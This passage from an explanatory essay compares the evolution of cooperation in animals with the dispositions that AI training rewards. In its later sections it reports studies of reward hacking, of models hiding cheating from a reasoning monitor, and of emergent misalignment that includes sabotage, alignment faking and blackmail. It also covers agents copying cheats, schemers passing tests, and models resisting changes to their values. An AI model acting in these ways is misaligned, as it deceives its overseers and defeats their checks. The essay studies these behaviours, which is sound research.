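Meeting this condition keeps defectors out but doesn't explain how tit-for-tat becomes common. A single tit-for-tat player among defectors is worse off for helping, because it gets nothing back. If w is 1/2, tit-for-tat does better than defecting only once half the population plays it. If w is 9/10, one player in 18 is enough. One accidental refusal can also start a long series of retaliations. More forgiving strategies, which sometimes help a partner who has just refused, avoid this.

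**Reputation.** Animals that never meet twice can still cooperate if they know how others have behaved. Suppose cooperators help everyone except known defectors, and know a partner's reputation with probability q. A cooperator among cooperators gains b − c per round of giving and receiving, and a defector among them gains (1 − q) × b. Cooperation pays if

q > c/b

If q is 1/2, the cooperator gains 2 and the defector 1.5. If q is 1/5, the defector gains 2.4 and does better.

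Refusing to help a defector can look like defection. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) simulated the evolution of rules for assigning reputations in *Stern-Judging*. Under the rule that emerged, individuals earn a good reputation by helping those with a good reputation or refusing to help those with a bad one, and they earn a bad reputation by doing the opposite. A cooperator can then refuse to help a defector without losing its good reputation.

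**Partner choice.** Helping can also pay if others choose whom to associate with. Let V be the value of a partnership, and suppose that helping raises the chance of being chosen from p₀ to p₁. Helping pays if

(p₁ − p₀) × V > c

If a partnership is worth 5 and helping raises the chance of getting it from 0.2 to 0.6, the expected gain is 2, which outweighs a loss of 1 from helping. With only one possible partner, or no way to tell good partners from bad ones, helping wouldn't change the chance, so there would be no gain. Cleaner fish, which eat parasites off larger fish, are a likely example. They prefer to eat the larger fish's mucus, but a fish that gets bitten can go to another cleaner.

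**Punishment.** If others catch a defector with probability p and impose a loss of F, cooperating pays when

p × F > c

A loss of 4 is enough to deter defection if the chance of getting caught is 0.3, but not if it is 0.2. Punishers usually lose something by punishing, so we also have to explain why they do it. West and colleagues note that punishing may benefit the punisher directly, by making others in its group more cooperative, or indirectly, by making them more helpful to its relatives. Punishment can also enforce behaviour that helps nobody, since the inequality would be the same for any act that costs c.

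Many lists of mechanisms leave out partner choice and treat punishment as an addition to the others, but they include two more. One is the clustering of cooperators in space or in networks. In a simple model, clustering favours helping if b/c exceeds the average number of neighbours. The other is competition between groups. In another simple model, it favours helping only if b/c exceeds 1 + n/m, where n is the largest group size and m is the number of groups. With 20 groups of up to ten animals, the benefit must be more than 1.5 times the cost.

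Biologists disagree about whether these two are separate from kinship. West and colleagues classify a well-known model of clustering as kin selection, because neighbours tend to share the gene for helping. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* treats clustering as a distinct mechanism, and uses "kin selection" only for cases where animals recognise their relatives and treat them differently. The disagreement is largely about terms, because on both accounts cooperation spreads when cooperators interact with each other more often than they would by chance.

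A more important difference between the mechanisms is whether anyone has to notice the help. Reciprocity, reputation, partner choice and punishment all depend on how others respond, so a helper whose act goes undetected loses c and gains nothing. Selection can favour help between relatives even if the recipient never learns who helped. Selection through reputation can still produce animals that help unseen, if they can't tell when they are being watched. When q is 1/2, always helping is better than never helping. But an animal that could reliably tell, with little loss of fitness, would do better still by helping only when watched.

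### Has cooperation evolved repeatedly?

The most extreme cooperation occurs in *eusocial* species, such as honeybees. *Discrete but variable structure of animal societies* defines eusociality by three features: generations overlap, group members care for the young together, and many members are temporarily or permanently sterile. Ants, termites, and some wasps and other bees are also eusocial, as are naked mole-rats on most accounts.

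*The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* cites Hughes and colleagues, who counted eight independent origins of eusociality in the Hymenoptera, the order that contains ants, bees and wasps. Ants count as one origin because they all descend from a single eusocial ancestor.

Eusociality is therefore convergent but uncommon. *A Mid-Cretaceous Origin of Sociality in Xylocopine Bees* covers a group of bees that has had some form of social life for roughly 100 million years but has evolved true worker castes only twice. These bees are useful evidence because they include lineages that long had some of the apparent preconditions for eusociality and never evolved it.

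One proposed condition is that the mother mates with only one male. A young female is then as closely related, on average, to her mother's offspring as to her own (r = 1/2 in both cases), so selection favours giving up one offspring if this lets her raise slightly more than one extra sibling. If the mother mates with many males, most of the siblings are half-siblings. In an ordinary species, r is 1/4 for half-siblings, so she would have to raise more than two of them for each offspring she gave up.

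Hughes and colleagues inferred that the ancestors of all eight eusocial lineages mated once. This is weaker evidence than it seems because, as *The evolution of non-reproductive workers* points out, most ancestral species in the group probably mated once anyway. If 90 per cent did, all eight lineages would have such an ancestor 43 per cent of the time even if the number of matings had no effect. If only half did, the chance would be 0.4 per cent.

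Davies and Gardner (2018), in *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies*, note that monogamy is also associated with helping siblings in birds and mammals. But Nonacs (2011), in *Monogamy and high relatedness do not preferentially favor the evolution of cooperation*, found in simulations that helping often spread faster when females mated with several males. The siblings were less closely related, but it was more likely that at least one of them would become a helper.

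*Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality* combines a model with data from a paper wasp. In the model, eusociality can evolve even when females mate two or three times, if colonies are productive enough. At the productivity measured in the wasp, it could evolve only if females mated once. Boomsma (2025), in *Maternal manipulation in the social Hymenoptera*, argues that another model with multiple mating describes situations that never occurred in nature. Single mating therefore seems to make eusociality easier to evolve without being necessary. It is not sufficient either, since most insects that mate once are not eusocial.

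A milder form of cooperation is *cooperative breeding*, in which animals help to raise young that aren't their own. It has evolved many times in birds, mostly in two stages, with family living first and cooperative breeding second. *Family living sets the stage for cooperative breeding and ecological resilience* estimates rates of 0.01 to 0.04 for changes into and out of family living, and between family living and cooperative breeding. The estimated rate for changing directly from living without family to family-based cooperative breeding is only 0.002. Grown offspring that stay with their parents can help to raise their younger siblings. Some birds help unrelated young, but that system mostly evolved separately, in species that didn't live in families.

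Researchers agree less about reciprocity. West and colleagues cite several reviews which conclude that it is unlikely to matter much outside humans, because the conditions are so restrictive. An animal has to meet the same partner again, and its help has to depend on what that partner did before. Two animals that help each other aren't necessarily reciprocating, since they could be relatives, or each could benefit immediately from helping.

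*Evidence suggesting that reindeer mothers allonurse* supports the other side of the dispute. Reindeer mothers sometimes nurse each other's calves, and the evidence suggests that they do so partly in return for earlier nursing. The same evidence also fits *generalised reciprocity*, a looser rule under which an animal that has received help from anyone becomes more likely to help others. This rule requires less memory, since the animal needn't remember who helped it. Even if reciprocity turns out to be fairly common, we can't assume that it evolves wherever animals meet repeatedly.

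### Cheating evolves repeatedly too

Cooperation creates opportunities for cheats, which benefit from others' help without contributing. Cuckoos, cowbirds and other brood parasites lay their eggs in the nests of other species and leave the hosts to raise the chicks. Brood parasitism of this kind has evolved about seven times in birds, nearly as often as eusociality in the Hymenoptera.

Some ants are *social parasites*, whose queens live in other ants' colonies and have their young raised by the host workers. *Multi-queen breeding is associated with the origin of inquiline social parasitism* links the origin of this way of life to colonies with several queens. A likely reason is that a colony that already tolerates several queens is easier for another queen to exploit.

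Cheats also evolve among microbes. The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* releases molecules that collect iron, which any nearby cell can then absorb. Mutants that don't make these molecules save resources and use the ones other cells release. These mutants can spread in mixed cultures, but they do badly in a culture founded only by mutants, because no cell there makes the molecules. Whether cooperation survives therefore depends on how the cells are grouped, even when the bacteria and their food are the same.

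Cooperation evolves repeatedly where enough of the benefit of helping goes to the helper or its relatives, and animals direct their help at relatives or at partners who return the benefit. Ant workers that give up reproduction for their mother's colony will readily kill ants from a neighbouring colony. When too little of the benefit reaches the helper or its relatives, selection usually favours helping less.

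Cooperation can, however, outlast the condition under which it evolved. West and colleagues note that multiple mating makes it harder for eusociality to evolve, but that species which are already eusocial can evolve multiple mating. Honeybee queens, for instance, mate with a dozen or more males, yet their workers still seldom reproduce. By the time multiple mating evolved, workers were poorly equipped to breed alone. Workers today also eat most of the eggs that other workers lay, and this policing is a new condition that helps to maintain cooperation.

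### Breeding tame foxes

Breeders can select directly for how animals behave towards people, whether or not the behaviour benefits the animal in other ways. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from fur farms. He bred from those that showed the least fear when someone put a hand into their cage. Within about ten generations he had foxes that sought human attention. Some also had floppy ears, curled tails, white patches or longer breeding seasons. Belyaev thought selection for tameness had produced these traits as side effects, and that this explained why many domestic animals seem to share them. Biologists call this cluster of traits the *domestication syndrome*.

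Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019) found in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* that much of the cluster was older than the experiment. The foxes descended from animals that breeders on Prince Edward Island in Canada had kept since the 1880s. Those breeders had already selected for white markings. Their foxes were unusually friendly, and some had floppy ears. A 1922 photograph shows Leo Frank, a fur-trade promoter, holding one in his arms, six years before he supplied 65 pairs to Russia.

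Lord and colleagues proposed three tests for whether a trait is a side effect of tameness. The trait should appear or quickly become more common when selection for tameness begins, be more common in the selected population, and be more likely in the tamer animals within that population. They found no trait that passed all three tests in foxes or seven other domesticated mammals, often because nobody had collected the data. White patches occurred in 12 per cent of the selected foxes and 1 per cent of the unselected ones, and curled tails in 9 per cent of the selected foxes and 1 per cent of the unselected ones. Ears that stayed floppy past three weeks of age were very rare in both groups, at 0.23 per cent in the selected foxes and 0.17 per cent in the unselected ones. Both populations were small enough for chance alone to produce large genetic differences between them.

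*Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a 2020 reply, accepts some of the points about the foxes' history but argues that the three tests are too strict and exclude changes found in nearly all domestic animals, such as smaller brains. Lord, Larson and Karlsson answered in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that many of the comparisons behind the claim about brain size use the wrong wild animals. For example, one study compared domestic horses with Przewalski's horses, which are descended from early domestic horses. They concluded that tameness is the only trait domestic animals clearly share, and that this is because being tame is part of what "domesticated" means.

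Later work on skulls partly supports them. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* reports larger differences between wild and farmed foxes than between Belyaev's selected and unselected ones. The selected foxes differed somewhat from the unselected ones, but the samples were small. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* accepts that the syndrome exists but attributes it to changes in how domestic animals reproduce. Selecting for tameness may have some side effects, but the foxes are weak evidence that it produces a whole cluster of other traits.

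The dispute doesn't affect the main result, that selection made the foxes tamer. Selection probably worked so quickly because the founding population already varied in tameness. When Belyaev tried the same with wild river otters, few bred in captivity, and he abandoned the attempt. Tameness also isn't the same as cooperation, since the test with the hand measured fear, and no fox had to give anything up to help a person.

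## Which dispositions does current AI training reward?

Like Belyaev with his foxes, AI developers select for behaviour, and several different motives can lead to the same behaviour.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, 2025) describes a way to work out which motives a kind of training favours. It treats an AI as a collection of *cognitive patterns*, which are computations in the network that affect its actions. For each pattern, we ask which actions it would lead to and how much those actions would cause training to strengthen the pattern. The paper defines a motive as a pattern that favours actions the AI expects to bring about a certain result, such as a world full of paperclips or a closing bracket after every opening one.

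Suppose an AI writes programs, and its reward depends on how many tests each program passes and how highly another model rates it. An AI with any of three kinds of motive would earn the maximum reward. It might want reward itself, or something closely connected with it, such as being the version that developers release. It might be a schemer, which earns reward now to serve some later goal. Or it might have a set of narrow habits, such as passing tests and flattering raters, that together happen to earn the maximum reward.

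Developers usually want a model to be motivated to do what the user intends. This motive earns slightly less than the maximum reward because tests and raters make mistakes. If a test expects the wrong answer, for example, a correct program fails it. Suppose one task in 20 has a faulty test, and each faulty test raises the influence of the motive to pass tests by 1 per cent relative to the intended motive. After 10,000 tasks, 500 of them with faulty tests, the relative influence of the motive to pass tests has grown by a factor of 1.01^500, or about 145.

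That may not be enough for it to take over. If the intended motive began with 10,000 times as much influence, it still has about 69 times as much. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this with Bayesian reasoning, in which the conclusion depends on the starting probability as well as the evidence. Training also can't strengthen a cheat the AI never tries, and they think many current models finish training without trying some cheats that it would have rewarded. So we need to know both what each stage of training rewards and what the earlier stages left in place.

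### Imitating text and playing a character

In the first stage of training, when a language model learns to predict text, being cooperative doesn't improve its score. Suppose that nine in ten of the replies to some request in the training text are helpful and one is rude. If the network gives a helpful reply a probability of q, its average loss is

−0.9 × ln q − 0.1 × ln(1 − q)

The loss is lowest, at about 0.33, when q is 0.9. A network that expected a helpful reply 99 per cent of the time would have a higher loss of 0.47. This stage therefore rewards an accurate model of how people write, including rude people. It probably does little to select among motives, since the network's predictions have no consequences for it to pursue. But this stage supplies the patterns that later training strengthens or weakens, and Mallen and Shlegeris think it still has a substantial influence on how current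 models behave.

Developers also write a description, sometimes called a constitution, of the character they want, and train the network on conversations or documents that fit it. The score rises as the network's output becomes more like what that character would write. A cooperative disposition would raise the score, but so would skill at playing a cooperative character. Their scores would differ only if the examples include cases where a network playing the part would fail to match the character.

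Even so, this stage could matter a great deal by giving the intended motive a large head start. The evidence so far is mixed. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reviews several attempts to shape a model's later behaviour with specially written documents. Li and colleagues found that such documents can steer what a model learns from later training. Korbak and colleagues found that the benefits often disappeared after further training and did not carry over to more realistic tests. Khursheed and colleagues found that adding documents to training on a constitution brought no further benefit.

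### Pleasing judges and passing tests

In the next kind of training, a judge, either a person or another model, rates the AI's answers. Cooperative answers score well if the judge can recognise them. Otherwise, an answer that merely looks good scores just as well, and one that flatters the judge may score better. Suppose that admitting ignorance scores 0.4 points, a bluff that the judge misses scores 1, and a bluff that the judge catches scores 0. Bluffing then scores higher on average than admitting ignorance unless the judge catches at least 60 per cent of bluffs. The same kind of condition applies to punishment in animals.

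Developers can have judges rate an AI's plans instead of its results, so that the AI gains less from getting results by bad means. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that this doesn't disadvantage schemers, because a schemer will produce whatever the judge wants to see.

For tasks such as mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answer, so flattery doesn't raise the score. A cooperative AI does well if the check is right. But the check may also accept *reward hacking*, getting a good score through a flaw in the check without doing the task. For example, a program can recognise the test inputs and return the expected answers. Punishing an AI for thinking about cheating can backfire. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) recounts that when Baker and colleagues based part of the reward on a monitor of the models' written reasoning, models under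 strong training kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed it.

### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

Several experiments suggest that when an AI learns to cheat on programming tests, the lesson can extend well beyond programming. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained language models on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. One of the models, GPT-4o, then gave harmful or deceptive answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20 per cent of the time. This effect, called *emergent misalignment*, did not occur when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, although the code was the same. What the models learned therefore depended on what the code implied about its author.

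Jose and Stastny list later studies that found the effect in other model families, in models that reason at length before answering, and even in models trained on aesthetic preferences. The effect can also be hard to remove. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide it, so that it appears only when certain contexts trigger it.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that the same thing can happen when models learn by trial and error to cheat. They rewarded models for passing checks on programming tasks, but the models could fool the checks. The models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned, though none of this had earned them reward.

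Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights anyone can download. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, along with instructions that hinted at two ways to cheat. After only 24 training steps, the models that had discovered cheating cheated nearly every time. Jose and Stastny then tested the models in other situations, including one where the AI could use blackmail to stop its employer from installing a system that would detect misaligned AI. In another, it could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. The five models that cheated scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combined ten measures of misbehaviour. Misbehaviour did not rise in this way in models that never learned to cheat.

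The most effective remedy was to change the instructions. Jose and Stastny told some models during training that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". These models cheated too, but elsewhere they behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found the same with this method, called *inoculation prompting*. A plausible explanation is that cheating normally requires the model to disobey, so rewarding it also strengthens other traits that go with disobedience. When the instructions allow cheating, an obedient model can earn the reward too. However, Golechha and colleagues, who also repeated the experiment, found no measurable benefit in the models they tested.

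Jose and Stastny also tested whether they could protect a model in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 documents stating that reward hacking helps developers find flaws and is compatible with good behaviour. The model accepted this view and defended it in debates and under hostile questioning. Yet after the model learned to cheat, the four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, all worse than the five runs without them. If the documents made no difference, the chance of all four runs scoring worse than all five would be 1 in 126.

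Documents did work when they taught a new association. Jose and Stastny trained another model on documents that linked reward hacking with particular ethical stances, and the model adopted those stances when it learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a connection more easily than they can break an existing one. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to attach good traits to behaviour that training will reward anyway, but it also means that a model's sincere-sounding account of its values may not predict how it will respond to further training.

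### Copying a teammate's cheat

Even without further training, a model's behaviour can change a lot with its surroundings. Across 17 experiments, Vaid gave about 20,000 AI agents programming problems with one faulty test. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to stop and explain if they could not do the task properly. Seven per cent of the agents working alone cheated. Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' work. When it included a cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent of those who saw it cheated, compared with 4 per cent when it contained only honest work.

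Agents may have read the word "accepted" as permission. When Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. By itself, a statement that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests led 30 of 68 agents working alone to cheat. But permission can't be the whole explanation, because many agents copied cheats marked as rejected. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated. Agents could also see in the record how to pass the faulty test, which every correct program failed.

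Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the experiments, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could have copied an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. When an unmarked record contained one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82 per cent cheated despite a warning.

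The models' weights never changed, so the agents had not acquired a new disposition in the way a trained model does, but the effect lasted for a while. Among agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figure was 39 per cent. The later post *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* predicts that such influences will grow as copies of a model share memories and learn from one another, much as culture shapes people's motives.

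An agent does not have a cooperative disposition if it obeys a rule when alone but breaks it as soon as a teammate gets away with breaking it. Testing agents one at a time would not reveal this behavior.

### One policy or several?

Developers often alternate between kinds of training or mix them, partly to keep a model from forgetting what it learned earlier. Some alignment researchers proposed in 2026 that the result depends mainly on how easily the network can distinguish the kinds of training, and on how much the same skills and habits help in all of them. If so, the result need not be a compromise between the objectives, nor need it mostly reflect the latest one.

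If the same habits help with every objective, the network may learn a single general policy. If the objectives conflict but the network can tell which one applies, it may learn several *conditional policies* and switch between them. If it can't tell, each round of training may partly undo the last, and the network may alternate between policies without settling. How often the objectives change also matters. In experiments with small networks that learned changing sets of mathematical tasks, the networks were more likely to keep replacing what they knew, instead of finding a general method, when the tasks changed more slowly.

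Other researchers deliberately built a model with conditional policies. They trained it on a mix of transcripts so that it behaved like several policies combined, each with its own way of responding to two trigger phrases. They then rewarded correct answers to questions that followed one of the phrases. Performance on identical questions after the other phrase fell to zero, because training had selected a policy that did well with the first phrase and badly with the second. Because the researchers designed the model to fail this way, the experiment shows only that such failures are possible.

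Mallen and Shlegeris mention a more natural case, a model at Anthropic that was intent on reward hacking when it wrote code but behaved well in conversation. Developers who tested it only in conversation would have thought it safe. An AI's behavior could also depend on whether it seems to be in a test. Such an AI need not be planning anything, since it may have learned different habits for different situations.

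This offers another way to understand inoculation prompting. Training that rewards honesty in conversation and dishonesty in code encourages a model to develop two policies. If the instructions permit cheating in the coding exercise, a single policy of following instructions works in both settings.

### Who does the selecting?

Developers choose which trained models to release, and this second round of selection can work against motives that training rewards. For example, developers can credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeking model will accept, and the developers can then retrain or discard it. But a schemer that wants to be released has a reason to refuse.

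Suppose that out of 100 candidate models, 35 have the intended motive, 60 want reward and 5 are schemers. If tests catch 90 per cent of the reward-seekers, 20 per cent of the schemers and none of the others, 35 models with the intended motive remain, along with 6 reward-seekers and 4 schemers. Testing has raised the share of well-motivated models from 35 to 78 per cent, and also the share of schemers from 5 to 9 per cent. (The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.)

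After models are released, customers choose among them and companies copy whatever sells. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that this competition will favour selfish AIs. He argued that natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some spread more than others, and that AI systems meet all three conditions. An AI with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "don't break the law", so it will sometimes do better for its owner. On his account, companies and armies that insist on stricter rules will then lose to those that don't.

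Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that dog breeding also meets the three conditions, yet it has produced many meek and obedient animals because breeders kill aggressive dogs or keep them from reproducing. People likewise decide which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw, and will tend to reject those that seem selfish or deceitful. Competition needn't undermine this, because customers and regulators can demand safety. Airlines, for example, compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer.

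Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domesticated AI could still be harmful, since people also breed dogs to fight. They also agree with Hendrycks about AIs that copy themselves and compete without human supervision, as stray animals do. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make much the same distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment.

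Hendrycks's conclusion depends on AIs being able to spread without serving people well, while Boudry and Friederich's depends on people wanting safe AI and being able to recognise it. Recognising it is harder than wanting it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, object that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its outward behaviour, which makes rare disasters hard to rule out. If a model passes all of 10,000 tests, its true failure rate could still be about 1 in 3,300. That would mean some 300,000 failures in a billion uses, even if the model behaved the same in use as in tests.

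Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that breeders selected dogs for thousands of years without knowing genetics. That is true, but dogs never worked out what the breeders were looking for. Boudry and Friederich accept that a selfish AI might work out what its trainers are looking for and hide its motives, but they think explaining selfishness this way is circular, because the AI would have to be selfish already. Boudry adds that today's language models only appear to deceive, since their spread doesn't depend on whether they fool anyone.

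This may be right about a single conversation after release, but it leaves out training. If a misleading answer earns a better rating than an honest one, training strengthens whatever produced the misleading answer. That is a feedback loop, and it can begin by accident in an AI with no selfish aims.

There is less disagreement about policy. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without permission, and Boudry supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. Rana and Singh (2026) add in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators would need a measurable way to tell when a system can evolve.

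### A market for arithmetic

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested the effects of competition when no agent is scheming. Each simulation had 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 but with different written instructions. In each of 25 rounds, the agents received a difficult multiplication and subtraction problem and earned 100 units for any answer. Any agent that ran out of money was replaced by a new one with a reworded copy of a successful agent's instructions. The agents had no information about the payments and got no feedback.

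In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right at least 80 per cent of the time to break even. Accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token (a word or part of a word) that the agent wrote cost one unit, and an agent had to write 100 tokens or fewer to break even. The average fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent. The surviving instructions contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator".

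The second market never rewarded wrong answers. Accuracy fell because the model needs to write out its working to get such problems right, so selecting for brevity also selected for mistakes. When Pilgrim and colleagues removed agents at random instead, accuracy rose to 67 per cent. That rise could have been chance, but accuracy didn't fall, so the rewording of instructions doesn't explain the fall in the second market.

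Both sides of the dispute can find support here. In the second market, agents became useless to their customers without having any selfish aim, much as Hendrycks would expect. Competition was just as strong in the first market, but it made the agents better because somebody checked the answers and charged for mistakes. Many real customers pay by the token and can't easily check what they get, so their situation is closer to the second market.

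### Cooperation in populations of agents

Selection can also act on how AI agents treat one another. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), whose work Pilgrim and colleagues describe, had agents play a game in which they could give resources to others. After each of ten generations, the more successful half survived and advised the newcomers. Under this same rule, cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5, and decreased with GPT-4o. The experiment had no version without selection, so the changes might have come partly from how newcomers wrote their strategies.

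Population size matters too because, as in animals, the most successful behaviour depends on whom an individual competes with. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) used a game in which players contribute to a common target, and everyone risks a loss if the group misses it. Within a group, whoever contributes least ends up best off. When selection compared only the members of one small group, it favoured the model that gave least, Qwen3-235B. With a 90 per cent risk of loss, groups selected in this way reached the target in 47 per cent of games, compared with 76 per cent for groups chosen at random. In populations of at least seven or eight agents, selection favoured a different model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, when the risk was moderate or high.

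Agents that can read one another's strategies can also treat each opponent according to its strategy. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, ran tournaments in which each player published its strategy in plain language and a language model decided what the strategy implied for each opponent. Strategies that shared with cooperators and took from exploiters did better than those that always shared or always took. This kind of selection would favour AIs that cooperate with whoever can reward or punish them, but a cooperative disposition towards people has to last even when people can do neither.

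## Do separately trained models end up with the same dispositions?

If training makes a disposition convergent, models trained separately by different developers should tend to share it. Today's models resemble one another, but some of the similarities have little to do with dispositions. Others may come from shared ancestry, because the models learned from much of the same text.

### Representations

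A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its *representation* of the input. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that as networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some networks learn from pictures and others from text.

One of their tests used 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that a vision network represented most similarly, and the ten captions that a language model represented most similarly to that picture's caption. They then counted how many of those ten captions belonged to the ten pictures. The overlap was larger for better language models. Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on more tasks also had representations more similar to one another.

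Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with more pictures. For one pair of networks, the overlap was 13.5 per cent with 1,024 pictures but only 0.8 per cent with 15 million. With few pictures, both networks may match a car with any other car. With millions, the vision network can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that ten neighbours out of 15 million is a much finer test than ten out of 1,024, which explains at least part of the fall. But the overlap held steady when both networks used the same kind of input, so networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text seem to match more closely on broad categories than on details.

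Other measures compare all the distances between inputs, not only the nearest neighbours. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that these measures give wide and deep networks higher scores even when the representations are unrelated. They corrected for this by shuffling the captions and counting only the similarity above what the shuffled data produced. The correction lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision networks from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA, one of these measures, but the correlation stayed near 0.85 for the overlap of nearest neighbours. Shi and colleagues reply that the correction can also remove a real trend, and say it is still open whether the representations converge as a whole.

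Some of the similarity doesn't come from learning. The language models all use much the same architecture, and *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that their representations were more alike before training, when their weights were random (a CKA of 0.864), than after (0.612).

Even if separately trained models represented the world identically, that would tell us little about their dispositions, since two chess players can see the board the same way and want opposite results. Huh and colleagues suggest that representations converge partly because fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few. This makes sense for knowledge, since all the models are learning about the same world, but it is less convincing for goals, because models with different goals can behave identically in training.

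### Preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compared what models prefer. They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they would choose. They then estimated a utility for each outcome, a number for how much the model seemed to value it. In their method, the probability that a model chooses x over y is

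Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is how much that utility varies between answers, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If x's average utility is 1 higher and both variances (σ²) are 0.5, the model chooses x about 84 per cent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar utilities, and they suspect this is because the models' training text overlaps. Larger models were more averse to gaining power by force, but they were also less willing to have their values changed.

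Some of this convergence may come from better measurement. Weaker models answer less consistently, and random variation in answers makes any two models look more different than they are. Suppose the true correlation between models' utilities is 0.9 for weak and strong models alike. If half the variation in each weak model's measured utilities is noise, the measured correlation between two weak models will be only 0.45. If 5 per cent is noise in each strong model, the measured correlation between two strong models will be about 0.86.

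Forcing a choice can also create preferences that a model doesn't otherwise express. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models what they preferred and let them answer that they had no preference or that it depended. They gave one of these answers in 48 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a model's ranking of countries can change substantially with the kind of task.

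Such preferences also don't necessarily affect how well a model works. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) told seven models that a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome if their essay, translation or other text won a competition. Judges who didn't know the outcome preferred work done for outcomes the model had ranked high over work done for outcomes it had ranked low 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When Zhou and Ackerman instead urged the models to do well, judges preferred the result 76.8 per cent of the time.

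Very high correlations between models can also be misleading. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), ten models responded to 3,000 realistic dilemmas, and the values behind their choices correlated at 0.99 or more for every pair. But the models' average also correlated at 0.99 with the average of 47 people, so the measure hardly distinguishes models from people in general. Individual people varied much more than the models did, which is the more informative finding.

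In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models from ten developers choose between tasks and then start on the one they chose. The models' rankings of ten kinds of question typically correlated at about 0.79. Their rankings of work from nine industries correlated at only 0.5 to 0.6, and a few pairs of models showed no agreement.

All 20 models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The average effect was equivalent to choosing such a question about one time in seven over an otherwise equally attractive one. This is one of the better candidates for a shared disposition, but it isn't a cooperative one, because people sometimes need to hear unwelcome things. Wang and colleagues could not test the models before their later training, so we don't know which stage of training produced this tendency.

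### Open-ended answers

Models also give similar answers to requests that have no correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected answers to 100 such requests and used a program to score how close in meaning they were. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

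Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request will share a topic and a format. Among pairs of such answers that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent still scored above 0.8 for similarity. The original study's pairs passed that mark two to three times as often, so topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. For example, when 15 models wrote 750 metaphors about time, 80 per cent compared it to a river. However, neither study gave people the same task, and many of them might have thought of a river too.

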